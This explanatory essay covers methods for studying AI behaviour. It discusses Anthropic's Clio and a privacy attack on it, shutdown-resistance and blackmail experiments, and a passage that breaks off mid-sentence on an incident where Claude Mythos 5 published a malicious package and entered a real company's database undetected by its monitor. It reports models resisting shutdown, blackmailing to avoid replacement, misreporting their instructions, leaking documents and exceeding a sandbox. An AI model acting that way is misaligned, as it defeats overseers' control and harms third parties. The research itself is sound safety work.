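Clio takes a random sample of conversations and has a small model, originally Claude 3 Haiku, answer fixed questions about each one, such as what the user asked for. Anthropic calls the answers facets. The instructions limit each answer to two sentences and forbid names, other proper nouns and contact details. An ordinary program computes simpler facets, such as the number of turns.

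A second model turns each summary into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The k-means algorithm then divides the embeddings into *k* clusters. It places *k* centres, assigns every summary to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. Anthropic keeps *k* secret because abusers could use it to work out how much coordinated activity could go unnoticed.

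To name a cluster, Claude 3.5 Sonnet reads 50 random summaries from it and the 50 nearest summaries outside it, then writes a title and short description that distinguish the cluster from those nearby summaries. There can be thousands of clusters, so Claude also sorts them into broader categories, and sorts those again until a few dozen remain at the top. For example, Clio put a question about ranked matches in a Roblox game into "Advise on competitive gaming strategies and rankings", which ended up under media and entertainment.

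Clio drops any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. Another model then grades each description for privacy, from 1 (identifies an individual) to 5 (identifies nobody), and Clio removes those graded 1 or 2. Analysts see only the remaining descriptions and the counts. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that a run on 100,000 conversations costs $48.81, including $45 for the first step.

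### How accurate and how private it is

Nobody knows the true mix of topics in real traffic, so the investigators had Claude write 19,476 conversations on 20 known topics in 15 languages. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. On 19,488 conversations about harmful subjects, accuracy fell to 84%, perhaps partly because Claude is reluctant to write such material. In both tests Clio received the list of top-level topics in advance, so these figures don't measure how well it discovers unexpected categories. When Clio created its own categories, most were sensible, but it put many questions about geopolitics into a category that also covered troubleshooting technology.

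People also checked 200 summaries of real conversations and judged 96% of them accurate. The main fault was that summaries of long conversations on several topics left out some of the user's requests. This is a bigger problem for agents, whose transcripts can contain more than a thousand messages. As in Docent, the later steps can't recover what a summary leaves out.

The privacy audit used a model to grade 5,000 conversations at successive stages. About 10% of the raw conversations contained details that could identify a person or a specific group. After the summary step, about 1.5% did, and every cluster description passed. The grader had scored 98% on 1,237 test examples. But Clio uses the same kind of grader to remove bad clusters, so a leak that this kind of model can't recognise would pass both the filter and the audit.

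### Misuse and the errors of other classifiers

Anthropic's safety staff use Clio without the minimum cluster size or the privacy check, and they can trace results back to accounts. In one run they found a large cluster in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but the accounts turned out to be coordinated, and Anthropic banned them. Staff also used other clusters to find a group of accounts generating sexually explicit role-play with the same prompt structure, and people reselling access to Claude. In each case, staff investigated the accounts before acting.

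These cases suit Clio because coordinated abuse produces many similar conversations. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio isn't useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse and can't prove that a behaviour is absent. Very low rates are also sensitive to small errors. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes a run on 250,000 conversations in which requests that broke the company's election rules made up about 0.002%. If that is a share of the whole sample, it is about five conversations, and two or three grading mistakes would change the figure by about half.

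Clio also helped Anthropic find mistakes in its safety classifiers, the automated filters that flag harmful conversations. Claude rated how concerning each of 500,000 conversations was, and the investigators compared each cluster's average rating with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The two generally rose together, with a correlation of 0.71. In clusters where they disagreed, the investigators found that the classifiers had wrongly flagged job applications, security-related programming questions and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. The classifiers also often missed translations of sexually explicit material, and they flagged only 31% of conversations in a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes.

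This comparison treats Claude's ratings as correct. On 200 conversations they had a rank correlation of 0.84 with people's ratings, which is good enough to find suspicious clusters.

### Use on agents

In 2025 researchers applied Clio to more than four million conversations to study which economic tasks people bring to Claude, as Liu, Cohen and colleagues note in *Urania* (2025). Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) extended the approach to agents. Claude rated the risk and autonomy of 998,481 tool calls made through Anthropic's API, which customers use to build their own software on Claude. It then grouped similar calls into clusters.

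Claude classified 0.8% of the actions in the sample, or about 8,000, as irreversible. One of the riskiest clusters consisted of backdoors disguised as ordinary software features and designed to steal access keys. Anthropic believes many such thefts are tests, but its privacy rules prevent staff from opening the calls to check. It also has no reliable way to link separate API requests into sessions. In the invented case of reports-2, this kind of analysis could count the deletion as a risky action, but it couldn't trace the agent's steps from the full disk to the delete command.

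Anthropic can study whole sessions of Claude Code because it runs the product. In a sample of 500,000 user interruptions, Claude attributed 32% to missing technical context or corrections and 17% to Claude being slow, hanging or doing too much. A later Anthropic study covers about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people.

In spring 2026, Anthropic let three outside groups ask their own questions, each about roughly 250,000 conversations (Anthropic, 2026). One of them, METR, is using Claude Code sessions to estimate how much time coding agents save. None of the groups saw any conversations. Anthropic found that a badly worded question can produce misleading categories, and that these errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the underlying conversations.

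Transluce's warning about leading questions applies here too. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) gives an example in which Claude has to state every user's attitude to running and decides that someone who wants book recommendations dislikes it. Similarly, asking what the agent did wrong in each session, without allowing the answer "nothing notable", would make trouble look common. The instructions for naming clusters also slightly favour titles that clearly describe harm, so a cluster titled "hiding evidence" might contain sessions in which agents only tidied up files.

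### A published leak test and Anthropic's reply

In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested whether an outsider could extract private details from Clio's summaries. They built a local copy of Clio and gave it 1,000 real chats from a public dataset, plus invented medical chats as targets. The attacker knew a person's age, gender and one symptom, and could add chats to the pool. The goal was to learn the person's disease from the published summaries.

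When the attacker answered only if confident, it named a disease for 65% of the targets when Qwen models ran the copy and 17% when Claude models did, and it was nearly always right. The risk fell as the pool of chats grew. With Claude models and an attacker who knew five symptoms, the share dropped from 26% among 1,000 chats to 2% among 100,000.

The automated privacy check passed all 163 descriptions from which the attacker had learned a disease, and gave more than half of them the top grade. Its explanations cited the absence of names and addresses and described age, gender and illness as general information. In a smaller test on coding requests, the attacker recovered a secret access key in 56% of cases, and agent transcripts can also contain such keys.

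Annamalai and colleagues reported the problem to Anthropic, which acknowledged the risk, commented on the attack's feasibility, and said it was exploring better filters and tighter access. In August 2026 Anthropic published the results of an outside audit. Specialists at Imperial College London had spent two weeks trying to identify users from the cluster descriptions in the three outside studies. They identified no users, but linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially.

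Anthropic considers an attack using planted conversations impractical. An attacker wouldn't know when the company would draw its sample, few planted conversations would survive random sampling, and staff read every description before release. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit didn't cover this kind of attack, and that malicious actors reportedly already send very large numbers of conversations. The two results are compatible because the audit is good evidence that the published data alone don't expose people, while the attack shows that Clio's automated layers can fail against someone who can influence the data. Neither study tested the attack on the live system.

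### A formal guarantee and its cost

Clio's protection depends partly on models following instructions. Urania, developed at Google, uses differential privacy instead. An analysis *M* is differentially private if, for any two datasets *x* and *x′* that differ by one record, and any set *E* of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[M(x) \in E] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(x') \in E] + \delta$$

Under (ε, δ)-differential privacy, adding or removing one conversation can change the probability of any result only by a limited amount. Smaller values of ε and δ give stronger privacy.

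Urania groups conversations with a version of k-means that adds random noise and outputs only the cluster centres. It then adds noise to the cluster sizes and skips clusters whose noisy size is too small. It samples conversations from each remaining cluster, and a model picks up to five keywords for each conversation from a fixed list of about 200. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts, and another model writes the cluster's description from the top keywords without seeing any conversation. The privacy guarantee therefore holds even if a model fails to follow its instructions.

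Liu and colleagues ran a simplified copy of Clio on a public dataset of chatbot conversations and checked how many of the resulting topics Urania also found. The total ε below is the sum of the ε values used for the keyword list, clustering, cluster sizes and keyword counts.

| Setting | Total ε | Topics covered | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | unlimited | 90.7% | – |
| Very low privacy | 17 | 72.3% | about 3,700 |
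| Low privacy | 14 | 46.1% | about 3,300 |
| Medium privacy | 8 | 27.1% | – |
| High privacy | 5 | 7.8% | about 300 |

Even the "high privacy" setting gives a loose guarantee, because *e*⁵ is about 148. The guarantee also applies per conversation, so someone who contributes many gets weaker protection. Liu and colleagues suspect that the noisy clustering systematically leaves out certain kinds of conversation, though they couldn't tell which. Unusual agent behaviour would be an obvious candidate.

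A model grader chose Urania's descriptions in 62% to 70% of comparisons, but the published examples are less encouraging. When a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, the simplified Clio filed the conversation under "Russian Language Support and Communication", while Urania filed it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology".

Liu and colleagues also tested how well a simple detector could tell whether the data included one sensitive conversation. It scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against the simplified Clio, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect detection. With only 200 runs, chance could easily produce that gap. The attack by Annamalai and colleagues is better evidence, because with Claude models its confident answers were right 100% of the time against Clio and 48% against Urania, even with ε set to 25, a very loose privacy setting. Google has since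 applied Urania to real requests for image generation and editing, according to *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026).

### Who can open the individual record

Strong differential privacy rules out explaining a single action. If the output would be almost the same without the incident on reports-2, it can't reveal why the agent deleted the logs. Clio has no such guarantee, but it discards the details needed to explain one action. It could show that agents delete logs more often during some tasks than others, or that deletions became more common after a new model came out. To explain one deletion, investigators need the original transcript, including the line about test machines. They can't replay a two-sentence summary, and the ban on proper nouns may have removed the server or folder name that influenced the agent.

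When Anthropic uses Clio for research, the system extracts only general patterns, according to the company's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, and the August appendix adds that not even employees see the underlying conversations. However, Tamkin and colleagues write that for safety work, a small number of authorised staff can read individual conversations for limited purposes, such as enforcing the usage policy or auditing safety systems. It is unclear whether this exception would cover a customer's agent that deleted logs by mistake, since the customer would have broken no rule.

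Business customers may have stricter terms. Under zero data retention, Anthropic analyses prompts and responses and then discards them, so only the customer can still have a transcript. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) reports that Anthropic dropped this option for its most capable models, starting with Fable 5, and began keeping logs for 30 days to detect misuse spread over many sessions. Thirty days can be too short for an investigation, since Anthropic found the fourth incident in its own tests about seven months after it happened.

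Many regulated companies couldn't accept Anthropic storing their data. In *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026), Anthropic offers them storage in cloud accounts they control, which it will phase in from autumn 2026. Until that storage is ready, eligible customers get zero data retention on Fable 5 and 5.1. Under the new system, automated systems still scan the logs, but alerts go to the customer, and no Anthropic employee reviews them. The customer's own staff would have to explain a flagged action. They could replay the transcript if they had saved everything the model received, but they couldn't search other companies' logs to see whether the same thing had happened there.

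## Shutdown resistance and blackmail: testing the motive a model states

Researchers gave counterfactual replay an early trial in two artificial laboratory scenarios from 2025. They used it to test the obvious explanation of the models' actions, which in both cases was self-preservation. In the first, models disabled a program that was about to shut them down. In the second, models threatened to blackmail an executive who planned to replace them, and some wrote that their survival came first.

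### A shutdown notice during a maths test

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI agents, gave models a series of simple maths problems to fetch one at a time with a command. Partway through, a message warned that requesting the next problem would shut down the computer. The model could request it anyway and leave the task unfinished, or interfere with the shutdown script and carry on. Palisade's *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 interfered in 79 of the first 100 runs.

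Those runs contained no instruction to accept a shutdown. When Palisade added one, three OpenAI models still interfered in some runs, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro always complied. Critics pointed out that the instructions still conflicted, since a model can't both finish the problems and let the computer shut down. Palisade then tried four clearer prompts, the strongest of which gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction". Interference became rarer but didn't stop. Codex-mini interfered in 47% of runs even though it was instructed to accept a shutdown with the task unfinished.

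OpenAI doesn't release its models' chains of thought, so Palisade asked the models afterwards what they had done. Many said they had needed to finish the task. Some wrongly reported that their instructions had told them to override the shutdown. Others said that only the user had told them to accept shutdown, and that the developer's instructions outranked the user's. Palisade tested this last explanation by moving the instruction to accept shutdown into the developer's prompt. If the explanation had been true, interference with the shutdown should have fallen, but it rose.

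Palisade also tested for a survival motive. It told the models that the computer held the only copy of them and that they would never run again, and every model tested interfered more often. This is the best evidence for self-preservation in this case, but it is weak. Palisade thinks the models probably recognised such an unrealistic warning as fiction. A commenter on the post then wrote a prompt that described the task as a scoring system. A model earned points for finishing problems until a shutdown notice arrived, and after that only for letting the shutdown happen. Adding a very similar warning to this prompt didn't noticeably increase interference. A strong wish to survive should have increased it there too, although the commenter had tuned the prompt on two of the models.

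### Changing which instruction comes first

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind built a similar test for Gemini 2.5 Pro and read its reasoning. They ran each version 1,000 times and counted a run as compliant only if the model requested the next problem immediately after the shutdown notice.

| Version of the test | Runs that complied |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
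| Advance instruction to accept a shutdown | 84% |
| Shutdown takes precedence over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one after a wipe | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the shutdown comes after the task | 100% |

In the other 93% of runs, Gemini often tried to submit its answers early, save its work or read the script rather than sabotage the shutdown. Palisade counted only successful interference, which probably explains why it found full compliance when Gemini was given an advance instruction, while Rajamanoharan and Nanda found 84%.

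In the remaining 16% of runs, Gemini always wrote that it needed to complete its main task or at least keep its progress. Rajamanoharan and Nanda treated this as a hypothesis and drew two predictions from it, both of which held. If the model was unsure which instruction took priority, stating the priority should end the resistance. Moving the shutdown to the end should also stop it, because there would be no task left to protect.

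The second is the cleaner test because it left the original instructions unchanged. The prompt that stated the priority also told Gemini to keep requesting the next problem, because it had sometimes stopped acting, treating this as the way to accept a shutdown. Part of the rise from 84% to 100% may come from that added instruction rather than from stating the priority.

The threat of a wipe, meant to bring out any survival drive, produced no resistance in 1,000 runs. With 95% confidence, the true rate under that prompt is below about 0.3%. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also made no attempt to avoid shutdown in 500 runs of each clarified version. However, Gemini may not have treated the threat as real. It expressed doubt about whether the shutdown notice was part of the real challenge in a third of the non-compliant runs without an advance instruction, and in 89% of those with one. A model that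 treats the situation as a puzzle may try to get around the shutdown as part of solving it, and the threat of a wipe may then have no effect.

BlueDot Impact's one-week student project, *Shutdown resistance revisited*, gives some independent support. It reran Palisade's code on o4-mini, which interfered with shutdown in about 15% of 100 runs, compared with the 23.4% Palisade had measured. With prompts modelled on the DeepMind ones, the rate fell to zero, although 100 runs can't rule out a true rate of up to about 3%.

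### Palisade's reply and its later experiments

Palisade replied that it had never attributed the behaviour to an overall survival motive, and agreed that a drive to complete tasks explains much of it. It disputed that clear instructions always solve the problem. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) summarises Palisade's larger study of thirteen models, by Schlatter and colleagues. Without an instruction to accept shutdown, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. With that instruction, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when told to accept shutdown even if this interfered with its task, but in only 2% when told that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

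Grok 4 therefore fits the DeepMind explanation better than it first appears. It mostly complied once the prompt made clear which instruction took priority, but the prompt had to be much blunter than for the other models. Rajamanoharan and Nanda also tried Palisade's clearer prompts in their own version of the test and found them less effective than their own, so at least part of the disagreement comes from wording.

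Palisade also objects that an investigator who tries enough prompts can find one that stops almost any particular behaviour. Such a prompt has the same weakness as the invented rule against deleting audit logs on reports-2. The objection is weaker against the version in which the shutdown came after the task, because that version removed a suspected cause instead of adding a prohibition.

People who accept the task-completion explanation still disagree about how reassuring it is. Thorstad describes an older argument that staying switched on helps with almost any goal, so agents with very different goals may all resist shutdown. On this view, a model that disables a script to finish its maths problems is an example of the danger, even if it doesn't value survival for its own sake. Nanda answers that a prompt can overrule a goal that came from a prompt, but may not be able to overrule one the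 model carries from task to task. The experiments support him for these models and this task, but they can't show whether prompts will still be enough when a model has worked towards a goal for weeks, or when the developer didn't foresee the conflict. Thorstad adds that none of the models in the larger study had to choose between shutting down and causing serious harm.

Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* (2026) later extended the test to a robot dog. A language model controlled the dog on patrol and could see a person press its shutdown button. The model acted to prevent the shutdown in 3 of 10 physical trials and 52 of 100 simulated ones. In simulation, explicit instructions to allow shutdown reduced the behaviour but didn't end it. The simulated result shows that the behaviour isn't confined to maths problems. But a shutdown also interrupts the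 patrol, so the rates alone can't separate a wish to survive from a wish to finish the task. In *Help keep AI under human control* (2025), Palisade acknowledges that behavioural research mostly shows that a model *can* act in a certain way. It plans to vary prompts, environments and model versions systematically to learn when and why.

### Blackmail with more than one possible motive

Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* (2025) gave 16 models the role of an email assistant at an invented company. In the main version, the instructions set a goal, such as serving American interests. The emails showed that the company was moving away from that goal, that an executive would replace the assistant later that day, and that he was having an affair. They also suggested that colleagues had already failed to change his mind and that nobody else could intervene in time. Anthropic had repeatedly revised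 the prompts to make harmful behaviour more likely in two of its own models, so the paper's rates can't show how often such behaviour would happen in ordinary use.

Anthropic then removed the possible motives. The table gives blackmail rates for four of the models, with 100 runs for each of the first two versions.

| Model | Goal conflict and replacement | Replacement only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
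| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79% | 25% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | about 0% | 0% |

Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 behave similarly in the first column but very differently in the second. The threat of replacement was nearly enough by itself to produce the behavior in Opus 4, while in GPT-4.1 the conflict over goals was also needed. But the edit both removed the assigned goal and described the new system as having the same priorities as the old one, so the table can't show which change affected GPT-4.1's behavior.

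In a separate scenario, Anthropic kept the goal conflict but guaranteed that the model would not be replaced. Every model still leaked confidential documents to a supposed rival company in some runs. Harmful behaviour in these scenarios therefore doesn't require a threat to the model, although leaking documents may have different causes from blackmail.

The models' reasoning pointed to several motives. Some wrote that self-preservation was critical. Others wrote that they had served the company well, so shutting them down must be bad for it, or expressed doubt that the new system really had the same priorities. Anthropic suspected a mixture of motives and left the question open.

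*If we had a misalignment warning shot* summarises a later experiment in which Hopman and colleagues deleted a line from the prompt that told the model to consider what its situation implied for its ability to continue pursuing its goals. Claude Opus 4.1's blackmail rate fell from 86% to 18%, so most of the blackmail depended on that line, but the remaining 18% needs another explanation.

Anthropic also asked Claude Opus 4 to decide, before acting, whether it was in a test. Over 500 runs, it said the situation was real in about 107 and blackmailed in 55.1% of those. It said it was in a test in about 324 and blackmailed in 6.5% of those. The scenario might therefore understate how often a model would blackmail if it believed the situation was real. But Anthropic didn't control what the model concluded. The same earlier reasoning could have led it both to call the situation real and to plan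 blackmail, in which case changing the stated belief would have little effect. Anthropic says it can't be sure, partly because stated reasoning may not reflect what produced the action.

### Deleting a sentence and rerunning the model

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues tested the written motive directly with a sentence-level resampling test. They collected 20 chains of thought that ended in blackmail from each of four open-weight models, including DeepSeek-R1. Rajamanoharan and Nanda were co-authors, so the best-known challenges to the self-preservation explanation for shutdown resistance and for blackmail come partly from the same people.

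1. Split the chain of thought into sentences and choose one, *S*ᵢ, such as "My primary goal is survival."
2. Keep everything before *S*ᵢ, delete it and everything after it, and let the model continue from there 100 times.
3. Compare the first new sentence in each continuation, *T*ᵢ, with the deleted one. Keep only the continuations in which the embeddings of the two sentences are sufficiently different.
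4. Have a model grader sort the final responses into six categories, from accepting the replacement to explicit blackmail.
5. Compare these outcomes with the outcomes of runs that continue from a point just after *S*ᵢ, with the sentence left in place.

The importance of the sentence is the difference between the two sets of outcomes:

$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A'_i \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A_i)\,\big]$$

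Here *A*ᵢ is the outcome with the sentence present and *A*′ᵢ the outcome after resampling. The symbol ≉ means "differs in meaning from". *D*ₖₗ, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_a p(a)\,\ln\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

The importance is zero if the distributions are identical. Suppose there were only two outcomes, and the model blackmailed in 60% of runs with the sentence. If the rate without it were 20%, the importance would be about 0.33, and if the rate were 57%, it would be about 0.002. The measure covers all six categories at once, but it doesn't show whether a sentence made blackmail more or less likely.

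This simple version gave roughly equal importance to every kind of sentence, partly because a model can restate a deleted idea a few lines later. Macar and colleagues therefore searched each continuation for the closest match to the deleted sentence, resampled from that point, and repeated this until the idea stopped coming back. They define an idea's resilience as the number of rounds it survives. Statements about self-preservation were the least resilient, disappearing after about one to four rounds.

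The improved measure uses only the continuations in which the idea never returns:

$$\text{importance}^{++}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A'_i \mid T_j \not\approx S_i \text{ for all } j \ge i)\;\|\;p(A_i)\,\big]$$

It was about 0.001 to 0.003 for self-preservation statements, a shift of only a few percentage points in the two-outcome example. Sentences that formed a plan, such as proposing to email the executive about exposing the affair, scored higher. That ranking shows where the model became committed to blackmail, but it is weaker evidence of why, since proposing a threat is already close to making one.

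The improved measure introduces a selection problem, because continuations in which survival never comes up again may differ from the rest in other ways. Such a difference could create a false effect or, less plausibly, hide a real one. Macar and colleagues also inserted self-preservation statements at various points in the reasoning, which avoids this problem, and again found almost no effect on the blackmail rate.

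Both tests left the emails about the threatened replacement in the prompt, along with the line that Hopman and colleagues later found so influential. The results are therefore compatible with Anthropic's. Information about being replaced can make blackmail much more likely even if the sentence "my survival comes first" adds almost nothing.

Another experiment in *Thought Branches* shows that a hint can influence a model's reasoning without appearing in any one sentence of it. A small DeepSeek model answered multiple-choice questions that included a hint towards a wrong answer. For each of 40 questions, the researchers took a chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They copied its first sentence into a prompt without the hint and had the model complete the reasoning 100 times, then did the same with the first two sentences, and so on. The model chose the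 hinted answer more often as they copied more sentences, and the increase was usually gradual. With the hint present, the model also wrote "Wait", a common sign of second thoughts, 30% less often.

A threat of replacement could affect reasoning in the same way, by slightly changing which facts the model mentions and which objections it raises. If so, deleting the sentences about survival would leave most of the influence in place. Investigators could check this by copying reasoning written under the threat into a version of the emails that omits the threat. Macar and colleagues call their finding suggestive and don't claim it proves that self-preservation plays no part. They did show that in these four models, an investigator who quoted the survival statements as the cause of the blackmail would probably have been wrong.

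### Why unnatural edits can mislead

Writing a replacement sentence by hand would take much less compute than sampling many continuations. Macar and colleagues compared the two methods by inserting doubts, ethical concerns and similar thoughts into a model's reasoning about blackmail. For "off-policy" edits, meaning text the model would be unlikely to write at that point, they used sentences written by hand, by another model, or by the same model in a different run. For "on-policy" edits, they sampled possible next sentences from the model and picked ones with the intended meaning.

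Most off-policy edits had little effect on the blackmail rate. On-policy edits had larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail. In one run, the investigators inserted the handwritten sentence "Actually, I'm not sure about this." The model ignored it and went on discussing who held the keycard to the server room. Across the blackmail runs, the model ignored about a quarter of off-policy edits, compared with 11.4% of on-policy ones.

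An investigator who saw only the handwritten edits might conclude that doubt doesn't influence blackmail, when the model had only ignored a sentence that didn't fit the rest of its reasoning. Replacing "this looks like a test machine" with a handwritten "this may serve customers" on reports-2 could fail in the same way. The agent might return to its earlier view in the next line. If the deletion rate then stayed the same, the investigator might wrongly conclude that the agent's belief about the machine didn't matter. The same problem can arise in replays of real incidents whenever investigators rewrite the agent's reasoning.

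The comparison doesn't fully isolate naturalness, because a sentence sampled in context, such as one calling the current idea speculative, also tends to be more specific than a general expression of doubt. This may account for part of its effect. Off-policy text can also be effective. In the file-lock experiment by Mouseli and Moayedi, agents followed reasoning written for a different history. On maths problems in *Thought Branches*, the model carried on unaffected after 9.2% of handwritten insertions and 32.3% of resampled ones, the reverse of the pattern for blackmail. It is safer to try both kinds of edit and check whether the model responds to the new sentence at all before interpreting an unchanged rate.

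Edits to the user's instructions or the emails avoid this problem because the model didn't write that text. The edits can still be implausible, as Palisade's warning about the only copy was.

### What newer work has found

The blackmail rates from 2025 no longer describe current Claude models. In a 2026 follow-up, Anthropic reports substantial progress in reducing misbehaviour on the original blackmail tests, and looks for other failures in a wider range of simulated workplaces. Lower rates after new training don't show why the older models blackmailed, since training can suppress a behaviour whatever its cause.

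Confusion about the task still explains some alarming results. According to *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda found that Gemini 3.1 Pro often treats a test as a puzzle that calls for unconventional methods, or as a simulation in which nothing has consequences. Singh studied Gemini 3 Pro in a task that allowed only one tool, which was broken. The model used other tools against its instructions, but stopped when the prompt explained what to do if the permitted tool failed. The essay advises investigators to avoid several features of the blackmail scenario, including prompts that push the model towards the behaviour and tasks with no legitimate way out. It also lists self-preservation among the motives that today's models don't reliably have, so the results of a test built around it may reflect the prompt more than the model.

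Fortune (2026) describes a University of California study in which models acted to keep other models from being shut down. This "peer preservation" became more common when the models knew that other models were present in the scenario. The researchers suggest that the models may be imitating human loyalty, or may be generally averse to harming other agents. These explanations need the same kind of test as the earlier ones. For example, investigators could replace the threatened model with an ordinary program that the task depends on equally. If the agent protected the program just as often, a drive to finish the task would be enough to explain its behaviour.

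## The Mythos 5 package upload: replaying a transcript with altered evidence

The shutdown and blackmail experiments used scenarios that researchers had written and could rerun from the start. In 2026 Anthropic applied similar methods to one run of 1,881 actions, in which Claude Mythos 5 broke into a real company's database.

The run was a capture-the-flag exercise that the company found when it searched its old test transcripts. Mythos 5's task was to hack an invented company, and the instructions said it was in a simulation with no internet access. A misconfiguration had left internet access open, and by about action 30 the model was using it. The model read a document saying that someone at the invented company regularly installed a certain Python package. No package of that name existed on PyPI, the main public registry for Python packages, so the model decided to publish a harmful one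 under that name and wait for its target to install it.

The model spent most of the run trying to open the accounts it needed, and at one point looked for money to pay for a phone number. Around action 1,400 it published the package. Fifteen outside machines installed the package, and PyPI took it down in less than an hour. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages to check them. One company's scanner leaked its access credentials, and the model used them to enter that company's live database. The session timed out while the model was preparing another package.

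### Two explanations of the same transcript

On 30 July Anthropic explained the incident mainly as a factual mistake by the model. The prompt had told the model that there was no internet, so it assumed the real systems it found were part of the exercise. The company described its incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software that runs the test). News reports such as Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* relayed this explanation the same day.

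According to the July report, the model wrote early in the run that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then dismissed this concern because it didn't recognise the certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for a website's identity, and took the systems' date of 2026 as proof that the environment was staged. Both the authorities and the date were genuine. Anthropic also criticised how far the model had gone, regardless of what it believed.

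On 9 September Anthropic withdrew the claim about belief and gave two other causes, biased reasoning about the signs of the real internet and recklessness, which here means a readiness to keep pursuing the task even when this could do harm. Anthropic had the same transcript in July. It changed its mind because further tests didn't fit the July explanation well, and because that explanation relied on what the model had said it believed. It now says that it shouldn't have made such strong claims on that basis, and that it had been in a hurry to disclose.

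If the model had made an honest mistake, better evidence should have corrected it and changed the model's behaviour, but if the model was looking for reasons to continue, it should mostly have responded with more excuses.

### The same evidence, out of context

Anthropic's main method was to read the model's actions and its chain of thought, which may be incomplete.

At action 81 the model wrote that PyPI's bot protection "smells like the REAL internet". At action 82 it wrote that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be an attack and not okay, and then that it was fairly confident the internet was simulated. Later, after finding many real internet domains, it called its surroundings a very elaborate simulation. When security scanners installed its package, it took them for scripted actors.

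This could mean that Mythos 5 was unable to recognise the signs. To check, the investigators showed separate instances of the model each tool result from the run on its own, and asked whether it was evidence of a real or a simulated system. These instances judged 79% of the results to be from real systems. In the original chain of thought, the investigators found only three places, or about 1%, where the model clearly read new evidence as a sign of the real internet. It described 72% of the results as part of the simulation and ignored the question for the other 27%. (Three cases are 1.1% of the total in Anthropic's chart, so the comparison seems to cover about 270 results, not all 1,881 actions.)

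Mythos 5 could therefore recognise the evidence, but the gap between 79% and 1% probably overstates its bias. The separate instances had to answer a direct question, while the original model was working on something else and didn't have to address the subject. They also saw each result without the earlier context, including the statement that there was no internet access. That statement is a good reason to interpret an ambiguous result differently. As Anthropic pointed out in July, security exercises often include realistic details, so a realistic target isn't clear evidence by itself.

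Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of how long that excuse can last:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times L_1 \times L_2 \times \dots \times L_n$$

The odds are for a real internet against a simulated one, and each *L* is how many times more likely a result is on the real internet than in a simulation. Suppose the instructions justify odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of a simulation, and each result is twice as likely on the real internet. After ten independent results the odds are about even, and after twenty they are about 1,000 to 1 in favour of the real internet. The numbers are invented, but a model that sees dozens of such results should become less sure that it is in a simulation.

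This calculation assumes that the results are independent. If the model believes it is inside a complete copy of the internet, it will expect every page to look real. Each *L* is then close to 1, and no amount of ordinary browsing will change that belief. But building such a copy for one exercise would be extraordinary, and Mythos 5 never tested the idea systematically. Anthropic calls this failure negligent as well as biased, since some steps in the model's plan, such as searching for cryptocurrency, were unlikely to belong to a capture-the-flag task.

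A fairer comparison would show each separate instance the original instructions along with the tool result. If the share judged real stayed near 79%, the instructions would explain little of the apparent bias. If the share fell to 20%, much of the apparent bias would be reasonable trust in the prompt.

The same reasoning also misled the monitor built on Claude Opus 4.8, which flagged almost none of the run.

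### Interrupting the model with questions

The investigators also cut the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. The figures below are approximate because they come from a chart.

| Point in the transcript | Answers acknowledging real-world impact |
|---|---|
| Shortly after committing to the upload (action 70) | 88% at the peak |
| Until action 170 | 60% |
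| By action 250 | 15% |
| From there to the first compaction (action 870) | 5–25% |
| From there to the second compaction, including publication | near 0% |
| After the second compaction (action 1,690) | 40%, then 30% |

This is a serious problem for the July explanation. Shortly after the model chose its plan, it usually conceded that real harm was possible. It conceded this less often as it saw more evidence that the internet was real, and almost never by the time it published the package.

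The answers may depend partly on how the latest summary happened to describe the situation. They shifted abruptly at the compactions, although the outside world stayed the same, and after the second compaction they moved back towards admitting harm.

They also depended on how and when the investigators asked. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers given right after a dangerous action and 17% of those given after other actions. This is weak evidence that it was excusing what it had just done. Anthropic notes that drawing more answers at the same points would barely improve the precision, because answers from the same point tend to agree. If an investigator draws *k* answers at each point and the correlation between them is ρ, then *n* answers carry about as much information as

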